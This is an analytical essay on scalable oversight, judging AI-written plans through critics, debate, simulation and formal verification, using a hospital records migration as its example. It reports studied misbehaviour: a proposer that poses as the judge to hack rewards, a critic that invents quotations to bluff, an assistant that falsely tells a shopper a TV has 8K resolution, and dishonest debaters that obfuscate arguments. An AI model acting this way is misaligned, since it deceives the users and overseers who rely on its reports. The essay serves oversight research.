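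Forecasting is closer to what a critic of plans has to do. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes the researcher already knew. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the models all faced the same outcomes. By this measure, two forecasters who always answered about 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they reached their answers in unrelated ways. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared bias. These models are now old, however.

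Shared errors make an AI judge too generous. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

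A critic that shares the proposer's training may therefore do much worse on the proposer's plans than on plans in general. Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of lacking the information that night nurses share logins. If their gaps are independent, the critic will have this information 90% of the time when the proposer lacks it. If the critic has a 60% chance of sharing the proposer's gap, it will have the information only 40% of the time. The critic has the information 90% of the time overall in both cases, but it is less useful as a reviewer in the second because the flaws that remain in a plan are mostly ones its proposer missed.

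The optimiser's curse makes this worse. A proposer that searches for plans its world model rates highly will tend to choose ones that the model overrates. A critic whose world model has the same errors will overrate them too.

### Diverse critics and written assumptions

A judge can use several different critics and make everyone state their assumptions. Both measures help, but neither fully solves the problem.

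Choosing models that differ seems to reduce shared failure. Tieman and Markou used a text compression program to measure how much structure the models' writing had in common. The pairs that differed most had about 48% less excess shared failure than the most similar pairs. Differences in meaning had almost no effect, so a critic that gives different answers isn't necessarily independent. The study compared models in pairs and didn't test whether a team of dissimilar critics makes better decisions.

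Having several critics also helps more when the judge can tell which of them is right. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The judge can test a checkable objection even if only one critic raises it, but can only weigh or average the critics' predictions of how nurses will behave.

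Averaging does little when errors overlap. If forecasters are equally accurate and their errors correlate at $\rho$, then $n$ of them are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.77, no number of them is ever worth more than about 1.3. At 0.2, which is within the range Spiro gives for people, the limit is 5. So a panel that mixes people and AI models from different developers is probably better than a larger panel of similar models. (Whether critics improve by arguing with one another is a separate question.) Human critics may share some of the models' biases too, since models learn from human writing. Spiro found a similar pattern of bias in human forecasts from before ChatGPT, but with only five topics to compare, this is weak evidence.

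Writing down assumptions also shows the judge where the proposer's and critic's world models differ. Each could state what share of doses nurses will enter at the bedside if every entry takes 20 seconds longer. If the proposer writes 95% and the critic writes 40%, the director can set aside the argument about training. The hospital could check the estimates by slowing down its test system, asking a dozen nurses to work through a practice drug round, and counting the doses they enter at the bedside.

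But people can write down only the assumptions they notice. AI reviewers have the same difficulty, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with incomplete descriptions of methods. A list of assumptions is therefore most useful when people with different experience add to it. A night nurse who reads the plan for half an hour may add more than another language model would, because she knows about the shared login and has seen what her colleagues do when a screen freezes.

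## How much do AI critics and debate help?

A good critique gives the judge a checkable objection instead of a whole proposal to assess. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write such critiques. In one of their examples, the critique is that a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom when it is set in a video game. A judge can confirm this by finding the word "Minecraft" in the story.

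People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. The critiques also helped them find the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were generally better at criticising them too. Even so, the large models seemed to recognise some bad answers without identifying what was wrong with them.

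### Noticing a flaw and naming it

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can tell whether a long solution is flawed and identify the error, using solutions in which experts had marked the errors. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The best model named the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. When the researchers also gave a model the correct solution, it agreed with the experts about the first error 79% of the time, but a critic of the records plan has no correct plan to compare it with.

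The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reason. The best model found the fault in 40% of these, and human experts found it in 26%. The experts often disagreed with one another, so some of these misses may be reasonable differences over which fault to name. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

Identifying the cause of a problem, and not just noticing that there is one, matters more for plans than for answers. A director who hears that an answer is wrong can discard it. But if a critic correctly predicts that the switch-over will go badly and wrongly blames the training, the hospital may pay for more training and still lock out its night nurses.

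### A strong critic and a weak judge

Whether a critique helps also depends on what the judge does with it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed and why. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The paper compared this setup with "consultancy", in which the judge heard only the proposer.

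The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that require working out a rule from example grids. Programs can score both, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right. They scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had done their own checking.

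| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge did its own checking, without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

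The critic helped in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The size of the gain is less certain than it appears in the table. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, because that prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic.

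In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critique. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which mattered more. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference.

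Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case in which the critic changed the verdict. The task was to build a tree (a branching diagram) with $n$ nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given number $s$. The sum is smallest for a star, which has one root and $n-1$ leaves. The root's subtree has $n$ nodes and each leaf's has one, so the sum is $2n-1$. The proposer's program rejected only values of $s$ below $n$, so it accepted some impossible ones. On its own, the judge traced the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and approved the program. The critic pointed to the star and to a failing input, $n=3$ and $s=3$, where the sum has to be at least 5. The judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

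In another debate, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed a correct objection with high confidence. The proposer's program worked for every $n$ from 1 upwards but wrongly printed 4 when $n$ was 0, and the critic pointed this out. Before dismissing the objection, the judge made a table of checks in which the program handled $n=0$ as a special case, although the code contained no such case.

Nearly all of the gain came from the first critique. Without the later speeches, the judges in the three pairs that benefited gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Adding a second proposer's defence instead of a critique didn't produce the same gain on the programming problems.

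Elasky and colleagues want to use debate for research proposals and long-horizon plans, but they didn't test it on either. They suggest that a critic could expose a hidden causal assumption in a proposal, but they call this a hypothesis.

### When critics learn to win

The models in those debates weren't trained on the judge's verdicts. Models that are can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as *reward hacking*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) by training a model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge.

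Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic rewarded according to how often the judge rejected the solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when trained on the true answers. The gain from the critic in peak accuracy is small, but it probably matters more that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards, since developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

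This worked only because the researchers limited critique length. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. A critic of the records plan could explain the lapsed licence in 150 words, but might struggle to explain a problem involving six steps and two suppliers.

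Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable and improved the proposer's accuracy. So rebuttals may help when the critic has learned to mislead, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

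One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it still learned to quibble with them because it was rewarded for rejections. A critic of plans trained with the same kind of reward would probably object to sound plans too, and the judge would find it harder to tell which objections were quibbles. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier problems, the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Training a critic alongside the proposer therefore doesn't reliably make the critic honest.

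### Formal plans and programs that check them

For some planning puzzles, a program can check every plan without error. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, compared such a program with GPT-4 checking its own work on four tasks. Two were Blocksworld, which involves restacking blocks into a given arrangement, and Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle in disguised wording. The other two were colouring a network so that no two linked points match, and combining four numbers to make 24. If the checker rejected an answer, GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds.

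| Share of puzzles solved | First answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says right or wrong | Program names the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% |
| Network colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% |

The program helped in all four puzzles, while self-critique helped only in Blocksworld. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, which shows how a model that checks its own answers can discard a good one and finish with a worse one.

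GPT-4 also didn't need much feedback. It solved 40% of the colouring questions when the researchers asked each one up to 15 times, without telling it about earlier attempts, and let the program pick out a correct answer. Most of the benefit on these questions came from having a reliable test. Blocksworld seems to be an exception, since naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, while repeated guessing reached only 68%.

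These results are for a model from 2023. The stronger models in Elasky and colleagues' five pairs solved 60% to 74% of the problems by themselves and checked answers correctly 76% to 91% of the time. Language models are no longer generally worse at checking than at answering, at least for problems with a definite solution.

The records plan has no equivalent of the Blocksworld program. A hospital could write software to check whether each step has what it needs, and this would catch the licence that runs out before step 17. But the software could check only the requirements someone had entered, so it would miss the shared login.

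### People as judges

Human judges such as the hospital director have their own weaknesses. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw GPT-4's answers, then did their own research online, which left them more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. Half also received research questions from GPT-4 meant to help them test its answers, but this gave them no overall advantage.

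A smaller experiment with an older model was also discouraging. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could consult it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw its arguments for both options were right 73% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone. The experiment tested only these simple kinds of help, so it provides little evidence about longer debates. Its results do suggest that a director who has read a confident plan may look for evidence that supports it. The hospital could guard against this by having someone who doesn't know what the plan predicts test any objection.

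Another idea is to have people critique the critiques. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 graduates multiple-choice exam questions. In maths, people who answered directly were right 66% of the time, compared with 82.5% for those who compared two such answers and 90.6% for those who also saw two critiques of those answers.

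Much of this improvement came from having more people work on each question. A majority vote among several first-level critics, with about the same total effort, was right 86.6% of the time. On 64 questions, that is fewer than three questions short of 90.6%. On an English reading test, the extra level was almost no more accurate than the vote. When people reviewed maths answers from the larger of two AI models, their accuracy fell from 70% to 66% with yet another level, a difference of three questions that may be due to chance.

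Exam questions also have an answer that a careful reviewer can work out. But a critique of a critique of the supplier's timetable may only add a third opinion, unless a reviewer finds a fact that settles the matter.

### "The supplier will be late"

The critic in the tree problem could give the judge an input on which the program failed, but a critic who says that the supplier will be late with the pharmacy link has no comparable test to give. The evidence from code and maths carries over least well to predictions like this, because the critics in those experiments helped mostly by pointing to something the judge could test.

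A critic can still find facts that bear on the forecast. Suppose the director thinks the supplier is as likely to be late as on time. The critic points out that the supplier hasn't yet assigned any engineers to the job, and the director confirms this with a phone call. If 80% of late suppliers and 20% of punctual ones have no engineers assigned by this stage, the chance of lateness rises from 50% to 80%. The director has checked the fact about the engineers, but still has to trust someone's experience for the 80% and 20% figures.

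Turning forecasts into facts also makes it easier to tell whether the critic is worth using. Elasky and colleagues advise anyone considering debate to test whether the critic beats the judge on a sample of cases with known answers, and to read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. A hospital could try this on plans for finished projects, with the outcomes hidden. It would learn nothing about the plans it turned down, and with a sample of 20 projects it could detect only a very large difference between critic and judge. But the transcripts would still show how often the critic's objections contained something the director could check.

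### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate could in principle go deeper, with the critic challenging one part of the argument, then one part of the proposer's defence, and so on until the dispute is small enough for a judge to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value. The proposer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step that uses a software library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the working system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

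This fails if the critic knows that the argument is wrong but can't say where. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. For example, a quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime, even though nobody can find the two primes that produce it. A dishonest proposer claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number $X$ and none above it (apart from 1 and the number itself). One of these claims must be false, but the critic can only guess which. The proposer then divides whichever range the critic picks, and the debate almost always ends in a small range that contains no factors, so the judge sees the critic wrongly challenge a true claim.

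A judge could learn to distrust this trick. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by a similar one that people could use in ordinary language, on every physics question the two had been studying. The debater starts with a false answer and looks for a smaller claim that would support it, sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true. The debater then defends that claim in the same way. After enough rounds, the argument contains several false claims, and even the debater may not know which ones they are.

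Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano give two examples that reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single small claim, which is probably too much to ask.

This can happen with a plan even when everyone is honest. If the records plan rests on 100 assumptions and one of them is wrong enough to make the plan fail, a critic who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Hospitals often have trouble with such moves, so the critic may have good reason to expect a problem and still be unable to say which assumption is wrong. The proposer could answer that all ten assumptions the critic checked were correct.

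### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this by changing the critic's job. The proposer, called the prover, breaks the main claim into sub-claims. The critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. The prover earns points only for correctly identifying errors in the estimator's probabilities or for making a main claim that the estimator considers likely.

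In the example of the large number, suppose the prover divides the search for factors into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. The estimator gives each range a 10% chance of containing it. The prover can't do better than guess, so the range it picks will usually be free of factors, and the estimator's probability will be off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats this within that range, the estimator will be off by about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

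Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold its own, on average, against any dishonest prover without needing vastly more computing power than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only under further conditions. The prover must be able to answer every sub-claim correctly, and the argument must be *stable*. If each sub-claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

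$$P(\text{the conclusion changes})\le\rho\,\varepsilon,$$

where a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 revision fixes this.)

The paper's example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong for the claim to fail, so $\rho$ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

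A plan that depends on all 20 of its assumptions is much less stable. If each assumption has a 5% chance of being wrong and exactly one is always wrong, the plan always fails, so $\rho$ is $1/0.05=20$. In general, when an argument depends on every sub-claim, $\rho$ equals the number of sub-claims, which is the worst possible value. The method takes much less work than checking the whole argument only when $\rho$ is much smaller than the number of sub-claims.

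The estimator can defeat an unstable argument, even a correct one, by giving low probabilities to many sub-claims. This is a sensible way to err, since the judge rejects some good plans instead of accepting bad ones. It also gives proposers a reason to build in backups. If the hospital has three ways to get allergy records to the pharmacy and any one is enough, that part of the plan fails only when all three do, and $\rho$ falls to 1.

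The method still needs someone who can correctly judge the smallest claims at the end. A person can look up which version of a library is running, but no debate design can show the judge whether nurses will remember their training in month seven. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' results are also purely mathematical, so they don't show how well the method works with real models.

### Assumptions, rubrics and premortems

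A judge can make checkable objections more likely by requiring the proposer to list the plan's assumptions and the critic to attach a test to each one it disputes, with the result that would change its mind. "The training won't last" then becomes "ask ten nurses from last year's course to enter a dose, and I'll withdraw this if eight can do it". The hospital can run that test this week. Because the test concerns last year's course, it doesn't settle what will happen in month seven, but it gives the director more evidence than two opposing predictions would.

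A *rubric* is a list of requirements that a reviewer marks one at a time. For the records plan, it might cover who can postpone the switch-over, how long the old system will stay readable, and whether anyone has timed the pharmacists' checks. For a research plan, it might cover what the baseline is, whether the dataset exists, and which result would count against the hypothesis. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study of research ideas might have caught the nonexistent dataset if a rubric had required them to check for it.

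Elasky and colleagues plan to try rubrics on maths problems next. In their pilot debates, models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, so finding a bad step didn't show that the answer was wrong. Each item in a rubric gives the critic and judge something specific to check. But a proposer can learn to write whatever satisfies the rubric. A plan may name a person who can postpone the switch-over, even if that person wouldn't dare to do it. A rubric also contains only the problems its writers thought of, and the total score can be high when 19 answers are good and one is fatal to the plan.

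Specific questions may be especially useful when an AI critic compares an AI's plan with a person's, because AI judges tend to overrate the work of models like themselves. A critic asked whether each draft includes a tested way to return to the old system has less room for favouritism than one asked only which draft is better, and the director can check its answer.

A *premortem* is meant to find problems that aren't on any list. The people reviewing a plan imagine that it has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method, wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He credited the figure to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. But they counted and classified the reasons people gave for an event, and found that people gave more reasons,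 and more concrete ones, when they treated the event as certain. They didn't test whether the reasons were correct, so their study doesn't support Klein's claim.

More reasons may still help, since reviewers often miss a flaw because nobody thinks to ask about it, but someone has to test them. In a few minutes, an AI critic could write 200 stories of how the records move failed. If each took half an hour to test, the hospital would need 100 hours to test them all. The director would do better to ask for the ten that are quickest to test and would change the decision if true.

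## Does simulating a plan before approval reveal its flaws?

In a premortem, people imagine how a plan might fail. In a simulation, a program works it out from a starting situation and a set of assumptions. The hospital would first specify the starting state, such as 400 inpatients, 1,200 nurses and one pharmacy system. It would then run the records plan several hundred times inside a world model, varying the assumptions it is least sure of, and show the director how the runs ended. The critic's job is to attack the assumptions that change the verdict. Suppose the results look like this:

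| What the hospital changes | Runs in which the move succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing (each dose takes 5 seconds longer to enter than now) | 88% |
| The supplier delivers a week late | 87% |
| Admissions rise by 10% | 81% |
| Each dose takes 20 seconds longer to enter | 34% |

The critic can concentrate on data entry instead of arguing about a one-week delay. A nurse who gives 60 doses in a shift and has 10 minutes to spare can spend 10 extra seconds on each dose, so the hospital mainly needs to know whether data entry adds more than that. Someone can find out this week by timing 50 entries on the test system.

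The hospital can also simulate a ward-by-ward move from the same starting state, whereas in reality it could try only one plan from that state. The director would still be comparing predictions rather than actual outcomes, but would at least not be judging one plan in isolation.

Changing one assumption at a time can miss harmful combinations. The hospital might cope with a late supplier or with extra admissions, but not with a delay that pushes the switch-over into the busiest week of winter. Varying the assumptions also can't test an assumption nobody thought to include, such as that every night nurse has her own login.

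### Rating advice after seeing its results

Simulated outcomes may also make reviewers harder to fool. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied AI assistants trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which the assistant learns from people's ratings. People usually rate advice as soon as the conversation ends, before they have acted on it, so a high rating shows only that they expect a good result. Training can therefore reward an assistant for raising false hopes.

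Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing advice. Its *foresight value* is how well people expect things to turn out after talking to the assistant. Its *hindsight value* is how well things turn out, on average, according to a world model that hasn't seen the conversation. Advice still affects its hindsight value by changing what people do. But if the assistant falsely claims that a television has some feature, the claim raises the customer's expectations without changing the world model's prediction of what the customer will find in the box.

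The main experiment simulated a shop. A customer with one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, chose one of three products or bought nothing. The assistant could see each product's price and a list of eight features, some unspecified, while the customer had to ask about the features. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

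In one case, a customer was choosing among three televisions. Two had 8K resolution and cost \$1,438 and \$1,860, so buying the cheaper one would score 1 and buying the other would score 0.77. The third cost \$1,010 and had no stated resolution. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that it also had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers, judged the conversations and simulated the outcomes. Its preferences matched those of a majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios checked. The researchers trained one version of the assistant, Llama 2 7B, on immediate feedback and others on feedback the simulated customer gave after seeing limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement.

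| Feedback used in training | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The assistant trained on immediate feedback received almost perfect ratings, although its customers would have been much better off buying nothing. Training on feedback given after a simulated outcome made the assistant modestly useful. A second training algorithm gave similar results, with true scores of −0.51 for immediate feedback and 0.18 for feedback after a simulated outcome.

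Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios and prewritten replies. Right after the conversation, people rated the two versions about equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. Once buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement, the average rating was 2.65 for the version trained on immediate feedback and 3.71 for the other. The true scores were −0.16 for the first version and 0.43 for the second, and the regret rates, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, were 64% and 23%.

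This is good evidence that seeing results makes people's ratings more reliable, at least when the result is easy to work out. In this study, the result depended on whether a product had a certain feature. A simulation of the records plan would have to cover nine months, so errors could build up. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough for complex processes with many stages.

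One failure in the experiment also shows why reviewers need to see the alternatives. An assistant trained with simulated outcomes told a customer that a \$950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a \$770 one had them too. In this kind of training, customers learned only about the product they had bought, so they had no reason to complain. A director who sees only that the single-weekend switch succeeds in simulation could miss a cheaper plan in the same way.

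### When an inaccurate simulator still helps

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator can still help because its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading anyone about the result. The test in which the assistant's own model simulated the outcomes supports this. That model was less accurate than the larger one, but the assistant's true score was still positive.

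But the assistant can still influence what the customer buys. If the simulator wrongly assumes that every television from one maker has 8K resolution, training will reward the assistant for recommending that maker's televisions. Random errors tend to average out over thousands of examples, but an error that favours a particular action doesn't. So hindsight simulation protects much better against false promises than against a biased simulator.

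Gaps in a simulator become a serious problem for plans when a proposer searches for drafts that do well in it, because the winning draft may have won only because of a gap. This is an example of the optimiser's curse. The simulator also helps less if it shares the proposer's errors, as it would if one model both wrote the records plan and simulated it. The director could have different people build a second simulator and use it only to test the winning draft. This could expose a draft that won because of a gap in the first simulator, unless the second has the same gap.

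### Predicting experiments without running them

Simulation is most useful when its predictions are better than the reviewer's own. Research ideas are a good test of this because someone can eventually run the experiment. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers. The task was to predict, from descriptions that left out the results, which method had done better on most of the benchmarks.

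The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. They also recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics in language research.

| Who predicted | Number of pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, picked afterwards | 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 system | 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 system | 1,585 | 77% |
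| Trained GPT-4.1 system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

Models without this training did about as well as guessing. The scoring was strict, though, because a prediction counted as wrong if the model changed its answer when the two ideas swapped places.

The comparison with experts is less decisive than it looks because it covers only 45 pairs, of which the system got 29 right (64.4%) and the experts 22 (48.9%). The system also got 21 of the 33 unpublished ideas right, but coin tosses would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Those ideas came from the project in which Si and colleagues had researchers carry out AI and human proposals. The result on 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence that the system has some predictive ability. Wen and colleagues also found that the experts often favored mathematically complex ideas that didn't work, while the system didn't.

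However, a critic that only predicts the winner gives the judge no reasoning to check. The system reached 77% accuracy when the researchers trained it to answer directly, but only 48% when they trained it to write out its reasoning first. A director who received only a prediction about the records plan could do no more than decide whether to trust it.

Later work suggests that such forecasts don't require a very large model. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found that smaller models trained for the task matched or beat frontier models. They haven't yet shown how much the forecasts help people choose which ideas to pursue.

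By October 2026, a general model could make useful predictions without special training. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 how changes to an AI system, such as a new training schedule, would affect its performance. They had results from 2,653 experiments in nine settings. In five of those settings, they compared the model's ranking of untried changes with the true ranking. The correlation averaged 0.51 when the model had no records of earlier experiments in the same setting, and 0.77 when it did. If the effects roughly follow bell curves, these correlations correspond to picking the better of two changes 68% and 79% of the time.

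Records helped more than a better model or longer reasoning did. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models scored 0.64 with records, slightly above the strongest model's 0.62 without them. In another, 34 earlier results were enough to raise Claude's correlation from 0.48 to 0.62. The economists who forecast the key-pressing experiment seem to have benefited similarly from seeing a few real results first.

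Records from other settings helped less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test, and they can mislead. One system already used Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve performance by 0.018, because most similar changes elsewhere had helped. Performance instead fell by 0.036, close to the fall of 0.035 that Claude had predicted without any records. A critic who uses records from hospitals with a different pharmacy system to forecast this hospital's move could make the same mistake.

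AI agents can use these forecasts to preview their actions before taking them. Wang and colleagues simulated eight rounds of research. In each round, the model could choose from 16 new experiments but had time to run only three. Its best improvement was 15.8% larger when it began with records from the same setting than when it began with none. The researchers also describe two other systems from 2026. ForeAgent predicts which of two solutions will work better, then tests that prediction with an actual run. WMRL trains research agents by rewarding them for predicted results.

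ForeAgent's approach seems safer than training an agent on predicted results, because a real experiment can expose a bad forecast. An agent trained on predictions may learn to propose whatever the predictor overrates. The hospital can't try the switch-over first to check the forecast, so its plan is also more exposed to the predictor's errors.

### Checking every run the rules allow

Simulated runs are only a sample, so they can miss a rare failure. Formal checking is stricter because a program checks whether a plan meets its rules in every situation possible in the model.

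*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks AI-written plans against a user's stated rules. In its example, a family counsellor has to escort three relatives, one at a time, from a waiting room to a counselling room. One of them, Ann, can't be left alone with either of the others, as in the old puzzle about the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. The shortest solution takes seven trips and brings Ann back to the waiting room partway through. With four people and two rooms, there are only 16 possible arrangements, so a program can check them all.

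In VeriPlan, GPT-4 writes the plan. The system also translates the user's request into formal rules, such as "A must happen before B", and shows them in plain language so the user can correct them and set how strict each one should be. A *model checker*, a program that explores every state the plan can reach, reports any violations to the user and to GPT-4, which revises the plan. In a study with 12 people, these features improved users' opinion of the plans and their sense of control, but this doesn't show that more of the plans were right.

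The counsellor also has to state every rule that matters. If the other two relatives quarrel too and nobody mentions it, every plan VeriPlan approves will leave those two alone together on the first trip.

A language model can supply some of these unstated rules. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses one to check robots' plans, and in the paper's example it detects that a plan for making tea never adds any tea. But the model's approval doesn't prove that a plan is correct. In a simplified version of the example, the formal rule only requires the robot to heat water, add tea and serve it at some point, which leaves the model to check the order. The model also compares each action with only about five steps on either side, so it could miss a clash between steps 4 and 17 of the records plan.

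### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal checking to advanced AI systems. A world model would describe mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and a safety specification would define which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For the records move, the specification might limit the chance that the switch-over causes a patient to receive a drug they are allergic to.

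Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this level of assurance. A driverless car may complete a million miles safely, but that record could stop being a good guide to its safety if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

A proof has a similar weakness, because it is only as good as its world model. If the model gives every nurse a login, the proof can be flawless and the plan can still fail on the first night. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex for anyone to build an accurate enough model. They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each of $n$ steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

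$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

This formula guarantees 99% safety over 270 days only if $\varepsilon$, the model's chance of going wrong each day, is at most about 1 in 27,000. The proof can't establish that $\varepsilon$ is this small, so someone would have to show it with evidence about the hospital, which may be as hard to find as evidence for the original forecasts.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out plans complicated enough to endanger humanity, then accurate enough world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous AI needs to predict only the results of the plan it chooses, while a safety proof may have to cover everything the AI could do. People might also be unable to understand the AI's model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable.

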